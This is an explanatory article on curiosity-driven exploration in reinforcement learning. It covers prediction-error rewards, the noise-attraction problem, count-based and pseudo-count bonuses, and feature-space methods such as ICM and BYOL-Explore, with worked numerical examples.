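# Curiosity and exploration driven by world-model prediction error

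## What does it mean to reward an agent for prediction error?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of machine-learning methods that make an agent investigate its surroundings when its task gives it little or no guidance. The agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulation or a robot's body. It learns to predict the results of its actions and rewards itself when those predictions are wrong, which draws it towards things it cannot yet predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Munich, published the idea in 1990 and 1991. Researchers have since tried many substitutes for the raw error, largely because an agent rewarded for error can get stuck watching noise.

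The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) give the standard description in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks come in episodes, which stop at an end point such as the exit of a maze or a time limit, and then the agent starts again. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward. An agent with a camera sees only part of the state, and what it sees is called its observation.

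### Why random action fails

An untrained agent doesn't know where the reward is, so it has to try things. The simplest way is to try them at random. Under a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Amin and colleagues classify this as undirected exploration. Directed exploration instead uses what the agent has already learned to decide where to look next.

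Trying random actions works fairly well if rewards are frequent. It fails badly if reward is sparse, meaning that the agent gets nothing until it has completed a long sequence of correct steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this failure with a toy problem. The agent starts in the top left cell of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At every step it drops one row and moves left or right. It has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. The agent reaches the chest only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty.

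An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average. For $N = 50$, that is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's figure of "over a quintillion" looks like an error). An agent that remembers which button means "right" in each cell, and presses it whenever it knows, needs only $(N+1)/2$ episodes on average, or about 25. The difficulty therefore comes from exploring at random. The task's own reward doesn't help. Moving right is penalized and the chest is as likely to hold a bomb as a treasure, so an agent that follows its best current estimate never tries to reach it.

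The number of samples needed also grows exponentially outside this grid. With $A$ actions and a first reward about $H$ steps away, ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of $A^H$ samples, according to *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). Small rewards along the right path remove this difficulty, but small rewards along a wrong path bring it back, because the agent follows them into the wrong corner and stays there.

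Some real games have the same problem. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reports a test that ran a purely random policy 50,000 times, for at most 500 steps per run, to see how the total rewards varied. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore, nearly every run ended with the same total, which gives an agent little initial indication of where to go.

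### A reward the agent computes for itself

A person could place helpful rewards along the path by hand, but that requires knowing the path. Alternatively, the agent can generate the missing rewards from its own learning. To do this, it needs a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the agent's next observation from its current situation and action. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) already used the term this way.

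Schmidhuber started from the problem of training the world model. Engineers at the time often trained world models on randomly chosen actions. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, considered training the model and the controller (the part that chooses actions) at the same time. The controller could then settle into "the same silly actions all the time", and the model would never see what the other actions do. The model would stay poor, which would keep the controller repeating the same actions. Something had to push the controller towards experience that the model lacked.

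That push is an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself from its own experience or models, independent of any task. Reward that the task supplies, such as a game score, is extrinsic. The usual way to combine them, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also follow, is a weighted sum:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \, r_{\text{int}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. At $\beta = 0$ the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. If the task gives no reward, the agent learns from curiosity alone. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, because the intrinsic reward is a number like any other reward.

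Researchers typically fix the weight $\beta$ by hand, although it can strongly affect learning, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the agent maximises the combined reward rather than the task reward alone, a curiosity bonus that never fades can leave it with a final policy that is suboptimal for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this risk and allows the weight to shrink over time.

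### The 1991 proposal

What should $r_{\text{int}}$ be? Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, gave the first answer: pay the agent for any mismatch between the world model's expectation and what then happens. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as a distance,

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

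where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the next state that the model predicted from $s_t$ and $a_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the one that followed. If the model puts a robot at position (2, 3) and it ends up at (2, 7), the reward is 4. (The original system was slightly more roundabout. It had an extra output unit that learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learned actions that drove that unit up.)

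This reward is unusual because it shrinks as the agent collects it. Each surprising transition earns the agent a reward and then becomes training data for the model, so the next time the prediction is better and the reward is smaller. Schmidhuber described the controller as getting "bored", which here means only that the reward for a familiar situation has dropped and the agent has started to choose others. A later review, *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019), describes the arrangement as a contest between two networks, in which the controller maximises the same error that the model minimises.

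So the reward changes as the world model learns, unlike a game score, which is a fixed feature of the environment. The same action in the same state can bring a reward of 8 today and 1 next week. A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates an action's value from past rewards, so its estimates are always somewhat out of date.

The scheme also assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is high. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, later called this assumption optimistic. It is reasonable when the world is deterministic and the model is powerful enough to learn it. Otherwise, whether the model improves depends on why its error is high.

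### Ignorance, randomness and novelty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, makes the same distinction. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates it with an unfamiliar coin. After a handful of flips you don't know whether the coin is fair. A thousand flips would more or less settle that, but the next flip would still be just as random.

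Prediction error combines error that the model can still reduce by learning with error that it can't. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, a model that minimises its squared error on a fair coin ends up predicting 0.5, and it is then wrong by 0.5 on every flip. Bhaskara and Wang call this remainder the irreducible noise floor. Until the model has finished learning, its error also includes whatever it has yet to learn, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each. Error can also persist without randomness, because, as Schmidhuber points out, a model may lack the computing power to learn some part of the world. A reward based on error alone doesn't distinguish this kind of error from noise.

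More data removes ignorance only if it comes from the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places. Outcomes at the first are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the outcome at the second. A learner that gathers data only at the first place will never learn anything about the second, even though its uncertainty there is pure ignorance and a single observation would remove it. An exploring agent can choose where its next data come from, which is a great advantage over a learner with a fixed dataset. This also makes a bad exploration reward very harmful, because it can keep the agent in the wrong place and prevent it from learning about the others.

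Surprise also differs from novelty. Prediction error measures surprise, which occurs when something happens that the model did not predict. Novelty is how much a state differs from past experience, whether or not its consequences can be predicted. The thousandth roll of a die is surprising but not novel. When an agent looks at a familiar room from new angles, the images are novel, but a good model might predict all of them. The literature uses both terms loosely. Hou and colleagues, for instance, distinguish rewards for prediction error from rewards for state novelty, but also note that "novelty" is a name for reducible uncertainty.

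### Three rooms

These distinctions affect how an agent behaves. In a hypothetical example, an agent can visit any of three rooms, and its only reward is its prediction error in the room it visits.

- In the mastered room the model already predicts everything, so the error is 0.
- In the learnable room the error is 8 on the first visit, then 4, then 2, then 1, as the model learns.
- In the noise room everything is random, and the error is 5 on every visit, for ever.

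Suppose the agent knows what each room would pay next and goes to the highest bidder.

| Visit | Mastered room would pay | Learnable room would pay | Noise room would pay | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 | learnable room |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | noise room |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | noise room |
| every later visit | 0 | 4 | 5 | noise room |

The agent leaves the learnable room for good after one visit, even though it could still remove the remaining half of the original error. It spends the rest of its time in the one room where it can learn nothing.

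A better planner would settle on the noise room more reliably, because staying there maximizes the total reward. Over ten visits, going once to the learnable room and nine times to the noise room earns 8 + 45 = 53. An agent that first learned the learnable room properly, with four visits there and then six to the noise room, would earn 15 + 30 = 45.

Tuning $\beta$ doesn't repair this either. Add a task that pays 3 for every visit to the mastered room. With $\beta = 1$ the agent behaves as before, because 5 beats 3. With $\beta = 0.5$ the noise is worth only 2.5, so the agent looks into the learnable room once (for 4) and then settles down to the task. With $\beta = 0.3$ even that first look is worth only 2.4, and the agent never leaves the mastered room. No value of $\beta$ produces a second visit to the learnable room, since $4\beta$ is always less than $5\beta$. Shrinking the weight over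 time runs into the same inequality. A weight can make the agent less curious, but it can't change what the agent is curious about. For that the intrinsic reward has to measure something else, and the main candidates are these:

- Visit rarity: the fewer times the agent has been in a state, the more the state pays.
- Learning progress: the agent earns the fall in its model's error, an idea that Schmidhuber also published in 1991.
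- Disagreement among models: the agent trains several models on the same experience and earns the variance among their predictions.

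## How can an agent reward itself for visiting rare states?

Rewarding visits to rare states solves the three-room problem, though crudely. The agent receives a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for each visit to a room, where $n$ is the number of visits to that room, including the current one. The least-visited room always offers the largest reward, so the agent visits the rooms in turn. After nine visits it has been in each room three times, and the error in the learnable room has fallen from 8 to 1. The noise room is no more rewarding than the others, because the thousandth visit to any room gives the same small reward.

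The square root comes from statistics, by way of a problem about slot machines.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

In the bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and pulls one at a time. Always pulling the arm with the best average so far is risky, because one unlucky pull can make the player abandon the best arm permanently. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes a remedy in which the player computes a range for each arm that very probably contains its true average, then pulls the arm whose range has the highest upper end. If that range is narrow, the arm is close to the best. The arm may be poor if the range is wide, but pulling it narrows the range.

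This is optimism in the face of uncertainty: the player treats each unknown as being as good as the evidence still allows. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, give a well-known version, the upper confidence bound. At time $t$ the player picks the arm $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{r}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat{r}(a)$ is the arm's average payout so far and $n(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 4. Arm A scores 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and arm B scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the player pulls B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, the player returns to A once B has had about 58 pulls. The $\sqrt{n}$ is there because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

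### R-MAX and MBIE-EB

A Markov decision process is the simplest form of the previous section's setting. The agent always knows the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Optimism is harder to apply here than to slot machines because an untried action may be fifty steps away, so the agent has to plan a route to it.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives the agent a deliberately false world model. At the start, every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the maximum continues forever. The agent computes the best plan under this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the false entry for that state and action with the frequencies it observed, and plans again.

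The agent always follows its best plan and has no separate exploration mode. If that plan stays among pairs the agent knows, it must be close to optimal, because the model is accurate there and the plan scores higher than every alternative even though the model overrates unknown pairs. Otherwise, the plan has a fair chance of reaching an unknown pair, and the agent learns something. The number of pairs to learn is limited, so exploration must eventually end.

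Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, R-MAX gets within $2\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average reward. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the time $T$ that a good policy needs to reach its long-run average. This is much better than the exponential number that random action needs, but it can still be very large. With ten states, $T = 10$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof's threshold for counting a single state-action pair as known is about 64 billion trials.

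The proof also assumes that the agent always recognises which state it is in and knows the maximum reward in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz say the second assumption can probably be removed. They regard the result as interesting mainly for worlds where every state is reachable from every other. In other worlds, an agent that has to try everything may make a mistake it can't recover from.

R-MAX treats a pair it has tried once just like a pair it has tried almost often enough. Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) makes the optimism fade gradually. It values action $a$ in state $s$ as

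$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The first term is the average reward observed for that pair. The second is the value of the states the action leads to, weighted by their observed frequencies $\hat{T}$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The last term is the bonus. Because $\tilde{Q}$ includes the bonus and appears on both sides of the equation, a corridor that leads to an unexplored room becomes valuable too.

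MBIE-EB guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from its current state on all but about $|S|^2|A| / (\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee doesn't limit when the bad steps occur. The agent might take a million steps to reach some states, and it will make mistakes when it gets there. It also doesn't learn when it has finished exploring. The guarantee assumes that the states and actions are finite, the agent is told its state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent solves the equation above for all state-action pairs whenever its model changes.

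Later papers tightened the bounds. *Model-based reinforcement learning* modifies R-MAX so that the bound grows only linearly with the number of states, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. The theory is less complete beyond small tables. According to the review in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the same kind of optimism works in worlds that are linear in known features, with confidence sets replacing counts. For more general worlds, methods with guarantees exist but are not computationally efficient.

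These guarantees hold in random environments, which is the main theoretical argument for counting. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that no such guarantee exists for rewards based on prediction error.

### Why exact counts fail for images

An Atari agent's state is roughly the picture on the screen. Researchers often shrink the picture to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, which still leaves $8^{1764}$ possible pictures, or about $10^{1593}$. Almost every picture the agent encounters is new, so $n$ is nearly always zero and every state earns the same bonus.

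Exact counting goes wrong in the game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. It treats ten arrivals at the far side as ten different states because the cars are in different places each time, though a person would call them the same event. A useful count has to generalise, so that a visit to one state also counts in part as a visit to similar ones.

### Counting with a density model

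*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives such a count from a density model, a learned model that assigns a probability to each picture based on the pictures so far. The density model estimates only how common a picture is. It isn't a world model, because it ignores the order of the pictures and the agent's actions.

Let $p$ be the probability that the density model gives to a picture just before training on it, and $p'$ the probability it gives to the same picture just after. Now pretend that both numbers came from ordinary counting. Then there would be some count $N$ for this picture and some total $n$ such that

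$$p = \frac{N}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

because one more sighting adds one to both. The first equation gives $n = N/p$. Putting that into the second gives $p'(N/p + 1) = N + 1$, and solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

If $p = 0.02$ and $p' = 0.03$, then $N = 0.02 \times 0.97 / 0.01 \approx 1.9$, as if this picture had appeared about twice in 97 observations. For a second picture whose probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. Both pictures are equally probable before the update, but one more example raises the first picture's probability much more. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.72 for the first picture and 0.07 for the second. If the density model is a table of frequencies, the formula returns the true count.

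Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway with a policy that alternately waited for 250,000 frames and walked up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew roughly in line with the true count, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. This ranking was correct, as the true counts were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the far side. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong.

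The same paper connects counting with information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a model's parameters from a new observation. (The paper measures the reduction after the observation has arrived, as the distance between the model's beliefs before and after.) Information gain is hard to compute for a complex model, but the rise in log-probability is easy. Bellemare and colleagues call this rise the prediction gain, $PG = \ln p' - \ln p$, and prove for a broad class of density models that

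$$IG \le PG \le \frac{1}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad PG \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the example, $PG = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, while $1/N \approx 0.52$ and $1/\sqrt{N} \approx 0.72$. They conclude that a $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus makes an agent explore at least as much as an information-gain bonus would. They also cite Kolter and Ng's result that no bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so an agent rewarded only for immediate information gain explores too little.

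Bellemare and colleagues describe counting and intrinsic motivation as "two sides of the same coin", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the agent learns, so a large count bonus doesn't imply that it learned much. This learning is also about how common different images are, so an agent can learn a great deal without learning anything about what its actions do.

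### Montezuma's Revenge in 2016

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to a version of DQN, a standard agent that learns action values from the screen with a neural network. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned a policy that consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, the highest score reported at the time.

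A mixed Monte Carlo update also contributed to the agent's success. With this update, the agent learned partly from the actual total reward of each episode, rather than only passing reward back one step at a time. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the bonus and the update separately. On the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but an agent with both learned quickly. They attribute this to the bonus for a new room shrinking with each visit, so that it fades before a slow learner can use it.

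This gap between theory and practice affects all the methods below. MBIE-EB recomputes every value whenever its model changes, so the bonus for an unexplored room immediately affects values across the whole map. A deep learning agent has to find the room by chance, collect the bonus, and then learn how to return. Tang and colleagues say their own method still needs uninformed exploration at the beginning. A bonus for states already visited is a weaker incentive to explore than R-MAX's optimism about untried actions.

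### Better and simpler counters

Tang and colleagues return to a table of counts instead of using a density model. They convert each state into a short binary code and count how often each code occurs. Their simplest method, SimHash, takes the dot product of the state with each of $k$ random vectors and records the sign as one bit. Similar states tend to get the same code and so share a count, while a larger $k$ separates states more finely. The bonus is still $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the code's count.

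On four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, the learner failed completely without the bonus and reached the goal in every task with it. The Atari scores depended heavily on what went into the code:

| Method | Frostbite | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,869 | 0 | 121 |
| Codes from raw pixels | 4,683 | 0 | 263 |
| Codes from hand-designed features | 3,150 | 238 | 616 |
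| Codes from a learned encoding | 5,214 | 75 | 445 |
| Pseudo-count (different learner) | 1,450 | 3,439 | 369 |

The agents in the last row used a different learning algorithm that reuses old experience, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. The middle rows are more informative. Counting raw pixels didn't help on Montezuma's Revenge, but using features that encode where the objects are helped at least a little.

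Ostrovski and colleagues instead improved the density model, using PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The pseudo-count formula works only if training on a picture always raises its probability, but a neural network sometimes overshoots and lowers it, which makes $N$ negative. The network also learns at a constant rate, whereas the theory requires each update to have less effect than the last. The researchers worked around both problems by setting negative gains to zero and multiplying the gain by a factor that shrinks over time.

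The new agent reached a higher maximum score than the one with the older density model in 52 of 57 games. In Venture it averaged 1,356 against 82, but in Montezuma's Revenge it did worse (2,514 against 3,706), and in Pitfall! both scored 0. Because PixelCNN never stops adapting, the bonus for a big change of scene never quite disappears. Ostrovski and colleagues reported that the agent therefore kept going back to one side of a room with a torch in it, where there was no game reward.

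Lobel and colleagues count visits without a density model or hash table. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a fair coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with that state. The average of the flips tends to get closer to zero as the number of visits $n$ grows, and its expected square is $1/n$. After three visits, for example, the flips all agree a quarter of the time (squared average 1) and split two to one the rest of the time (squared average 1/9), so the expected square is $1/4 \times 1 + 3/4 \times 1/9 = 1/3$.

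To generalise this to images, Lobel and colleagues train a network to predict the flips from the state. The flips are unpredictable, so the best the network can do is output their average, and the size of that output gives the bonus. Using many coins per visit makes the estimate less noisy. On a completely unfamiliar state, the network tends to output something near zero, which would mean a huge count, so they add the output of a fixed random network to make new states start with a count of about 1.

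The experimenters tested the accuracy of the coin-flip bonus in a grid world where the agent saw only images but they knew the true counts. The bonus closely followed $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Random network distillation (RND), which works as a kind of soft count, followed the trend better than PixelCNN but with much more scatter. As a reward, the coin-flip bonus beat RND on 6 of 9 tasks with a simulated robot arm and on 4 of 5 other control tasks. On standard Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods did about equally well, and the coin-flip agent did better than RND only when the experimenters made the controls less reliable. That fits the theory, since count bonuses are designed for random environments.

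Work since 2025 mostly applies counting to new settings. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bonuses from a table the agent is already learning, which records the states it can expect to visit next. In RiverSwim, a small standard test of exploration, total reward was 25,000 with random exploration, 1.2 million with these bonuses, and 3.0 million with a version of the table that also reflects rewards. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers the agent away from states with low pseudo-counts, because an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't check its guesses about them. Other papers count the outputs of language models. *CDE* (2025) applies SimHash to a model's internal states, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the coin-flip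 network. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses learned pseudo-counts to select the least-explored lines of reasoning for training.

### What counting misses

An agent can understand a state much better or much worse than the number of visits suggests.

An agent may have nothing to learn from a rare state. In the three rooms, the counting agent spends two thirds of its visits where it has nothing to learn. In a deterministic world, an agent can learn a transition by seeing it once, yet the bonus for the second visit is still 71% of the bonus for the first. Lobel and colleagues acknowledge that $1/\sqrt{n}$ may be the wrong bonus in such a world. The problem is worse in a large environment, which can contain endless slightly different walls, each of them rare.

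An agent can also visit a state often and still understand it poorly. For example, it might stand in front of a control panel ten thousand times and press only one of the buttons. Counting states gives the panel a bonus of 0.01, whatever the other buttons do. Counting pairs of states and actions, as MBIE-EB does, would fix this case. Tang and colleagues tried that and saw no significant gain, possibly because their agents already acted randomly enough to try most actions in a new state. But pair counts don't help if the agent has pressed every button many times and its world model is still wrong, for instance because the result depends on the order of the presses.

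The bonus also depends on which states count as similar, a question Bellemare and colleagues left open. A density model over pixels treats states as similar when they look alike. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up a key opens up new parts of the level but changes only a few pixels, far fewer than an irrelevant flickering background would. Amin and colleagues describe a variant that computes the pseudo-count from features of the state, so similarity then depends on which features are chosen. Some methods also restart the count in every episode, so the agent is rewarded again for visiting a familiar room.

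## What should a curious agent try to predict?

Prediction-error bonuses depend on what the agent predicts, much as count bonuses depend on which states are treated as similar. The obvious target is the next camera image, with the squared error summed over all its pixels, but this gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose an agent picks up a key and ten pixels change from white to black, which its model didn't predict. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the error is 10. Elsewhere, trees are moving in the wind, and the model is off by 0.3 on each of 600 leaf pixels, for an error of 600 × 0.09 = 54. The agent gets a bonus over five times as large for watching the leaves as for picking up the key, and it can keep watching them indefinitely.

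*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind. Wind is hard to model and the position of each leaf is harder still, but neither matters to the agent. An image can change because of things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), or things it can't control that don't affect it, such as the leaves. Pathak and colleagues want curiosity to cover the first two kinds and ignore the third. They therefore compute predictions and errors in a feature space, an encoding of the observations that leaves out irrelevant detail. It is hard to get such an encoding without a person deciding what is relevant in each new environment.

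### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues' solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), learns the encoding from the agent's own actions. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the state $s_t$ into a shorter list of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$. In the experiments, the state was the last four grey images of 42 by 42 pixels (7,056 numbers) and the encoder reduced it to 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action the agent took between them. The agent knows what it did, so the correct answer is always available for training. The error in this guess trains both the inverse model and the encoder.
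3. A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next encoding, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward, with a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The forward model is the world model here, and the inverse model is needed only to train the encoder. If the encoder were trained only to reduce the forward model's error, it could give every image the same features. The forward model's predictions would then always be right, and the reward would always be zero. Training the encoder with the inverse model discourages this, because the inverse model can't infer the action from identical features.

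Inverse-dynamics features keep whatever helps identify the action. When the agent turns left, the walls slide to the right across the image, so the encoder has to represent the walls. Leaves look the same whichever way the agent turns, so training does not push the encoder to represent them.

I think this argument covers less than Pathak and colleagues wanted. The other driver's car can affect the agent, but its movement doesn't reveal what the agent just did, so the encoder may drop it along with the leaves. The encoder may also drop delayed effects. If a switch opens a door ten seconds later, the door's movement doesn't reveal what the agent is doing at that moment. Some noise may remain, too. If pressing a button fills a screen with static, the static is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) notes that inverse-dynamics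 features can filter out purely random noise but may fail when the noise depends on the agent's actions.

### Tests in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a version of the shooting game Doom with nine connected rooms. The game gave the agent a reward of 1 for finding a vest and no other reward, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. They compared ICM with the same learner without curiosity and with a version that predicted pixels.

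When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the learner without curiosity failed, while both curious versions learned the task about equally fast. From 350 steps away, the pixel version never succeeded, and ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of its runs (presumably two of the three). Agents given random numbers in place of the curiosity reward never reached the vest, so an arbitrary extra reward isn't enough.

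The most direct test of the features repeated the 270-step task with white noise covering 40% of the image. ICM still scored perfectly, and the pixel version did much worse than before. This supports the argument about irrelevant detail, although noise unrelated to the agent's actions is the easiest kind for these features to discard.

Even without added noise, the pixel version learned more slowly than ICM when each episode started in one of 17 places with different wall textures. Pathak and colleagues suggest that a pixel model has more to learn as the number of textures grows. They also trained agents on one map with curiosity alone, then moved them to a new map with new textures and a distant vest. The pretrained ICM agents learned faster than ICM agents starting from scratch, while the pixel version failed completely.

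The results in Super Mario Bros., where the agents received no reward from the game, were more mixed. An agent trained on Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training, compared with 42 for an agent trained from scratch on Level 3 for 5 million iterations. But further curiosity training on Level 3 reduced the first agent's distance to 98, a decline that better features don't prevent. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and could already predict most of what came before it, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly got worse.

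### Four feature spaces in 54 environments

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents with no task reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3-D mazes. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent whose only reward is 1 point for each step it stays alive achieves a high score. Without the signal, dying is just another transition, and a curious agent avoids it only if what follows is predictable.

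The experimenters used the squared error of a forward model as the reward, as in ICM, and varied the features. They tested raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, random features from a neural network whose random initial weights are never trained, and features from a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it, so the code keeps most of what is in the image, which can include noise.

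Burda and colleagues wanted features to be compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features contain everything important, since the agent gets no reward for discovering something that its features don't represent. Stable features don't change during training. The reward has to change as the forward model learns, but if the encoder is learning too, a familiar image can become surprising again just because its encoding has moved. Their ratings were:

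| | Pixels | Random features | Inverse-dynamics features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | no | maybe | yes | yes |
| Sufficient | yes | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Stable | yes | yes | no | no |

No option clearly meets all three criteria, so experiments have to settle the choice. The experimenters compared all four options on eight Atari games and Mario, using the game score, which the agents never saw, as a rough measure of exploration. Pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features. The experimenters therefore tested only random and inverse-dynamics features on the full set of 48 Atari games.

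Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and those with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 out of 48. A fair coin flipped 48 times gives at least 26 heads about a third of the time. On this evidence, learning the features made little difference on Atari. Burda and colleagues suspect that these games are visually simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information.

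Learned features did have an advantage on new Mario levels. Curiosity training on Level 1-1 helped agents with either kind of features on Level 1-2, which looks similar. On Level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, it helped only agents with inverse-dynamics features. Nothing makes a random network encode a daytime pipe and a night-time pipe alike, but inverse-dynamics training encourages it, because both pipes matter in the same way for working out whether Mario jumped. Two pairs of levels are not much evidence, though, and Burda and colleagues call for tests on many more.

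### BYOL-Explore

Inverse-dynamics features are learned through a separate task, predicting which action the agent took, and that task determines what the features miss. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) drops this task and uses a single prediction error to learn the agent's features, train its world model and compute its reward.

The encoder turns each image into a vector, and a recurrent network (a network with a memory) combines these vectors with the agent's past actions into a summary of what has happened so far. A second recurrent network starts from this summary and receives only the actions the agent takes next. It predicts the encoder's vectors for the next $K$ images, with $K = 8$ for Atari and $K = 10$ for 3-D tasks. The reward for reaching an image is the sum of the errors in all earlier predictions of that image's vector.

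The targets of these predictions come from a slow copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the encoder's current weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.99\,\phi + 0.01\,\theta$$

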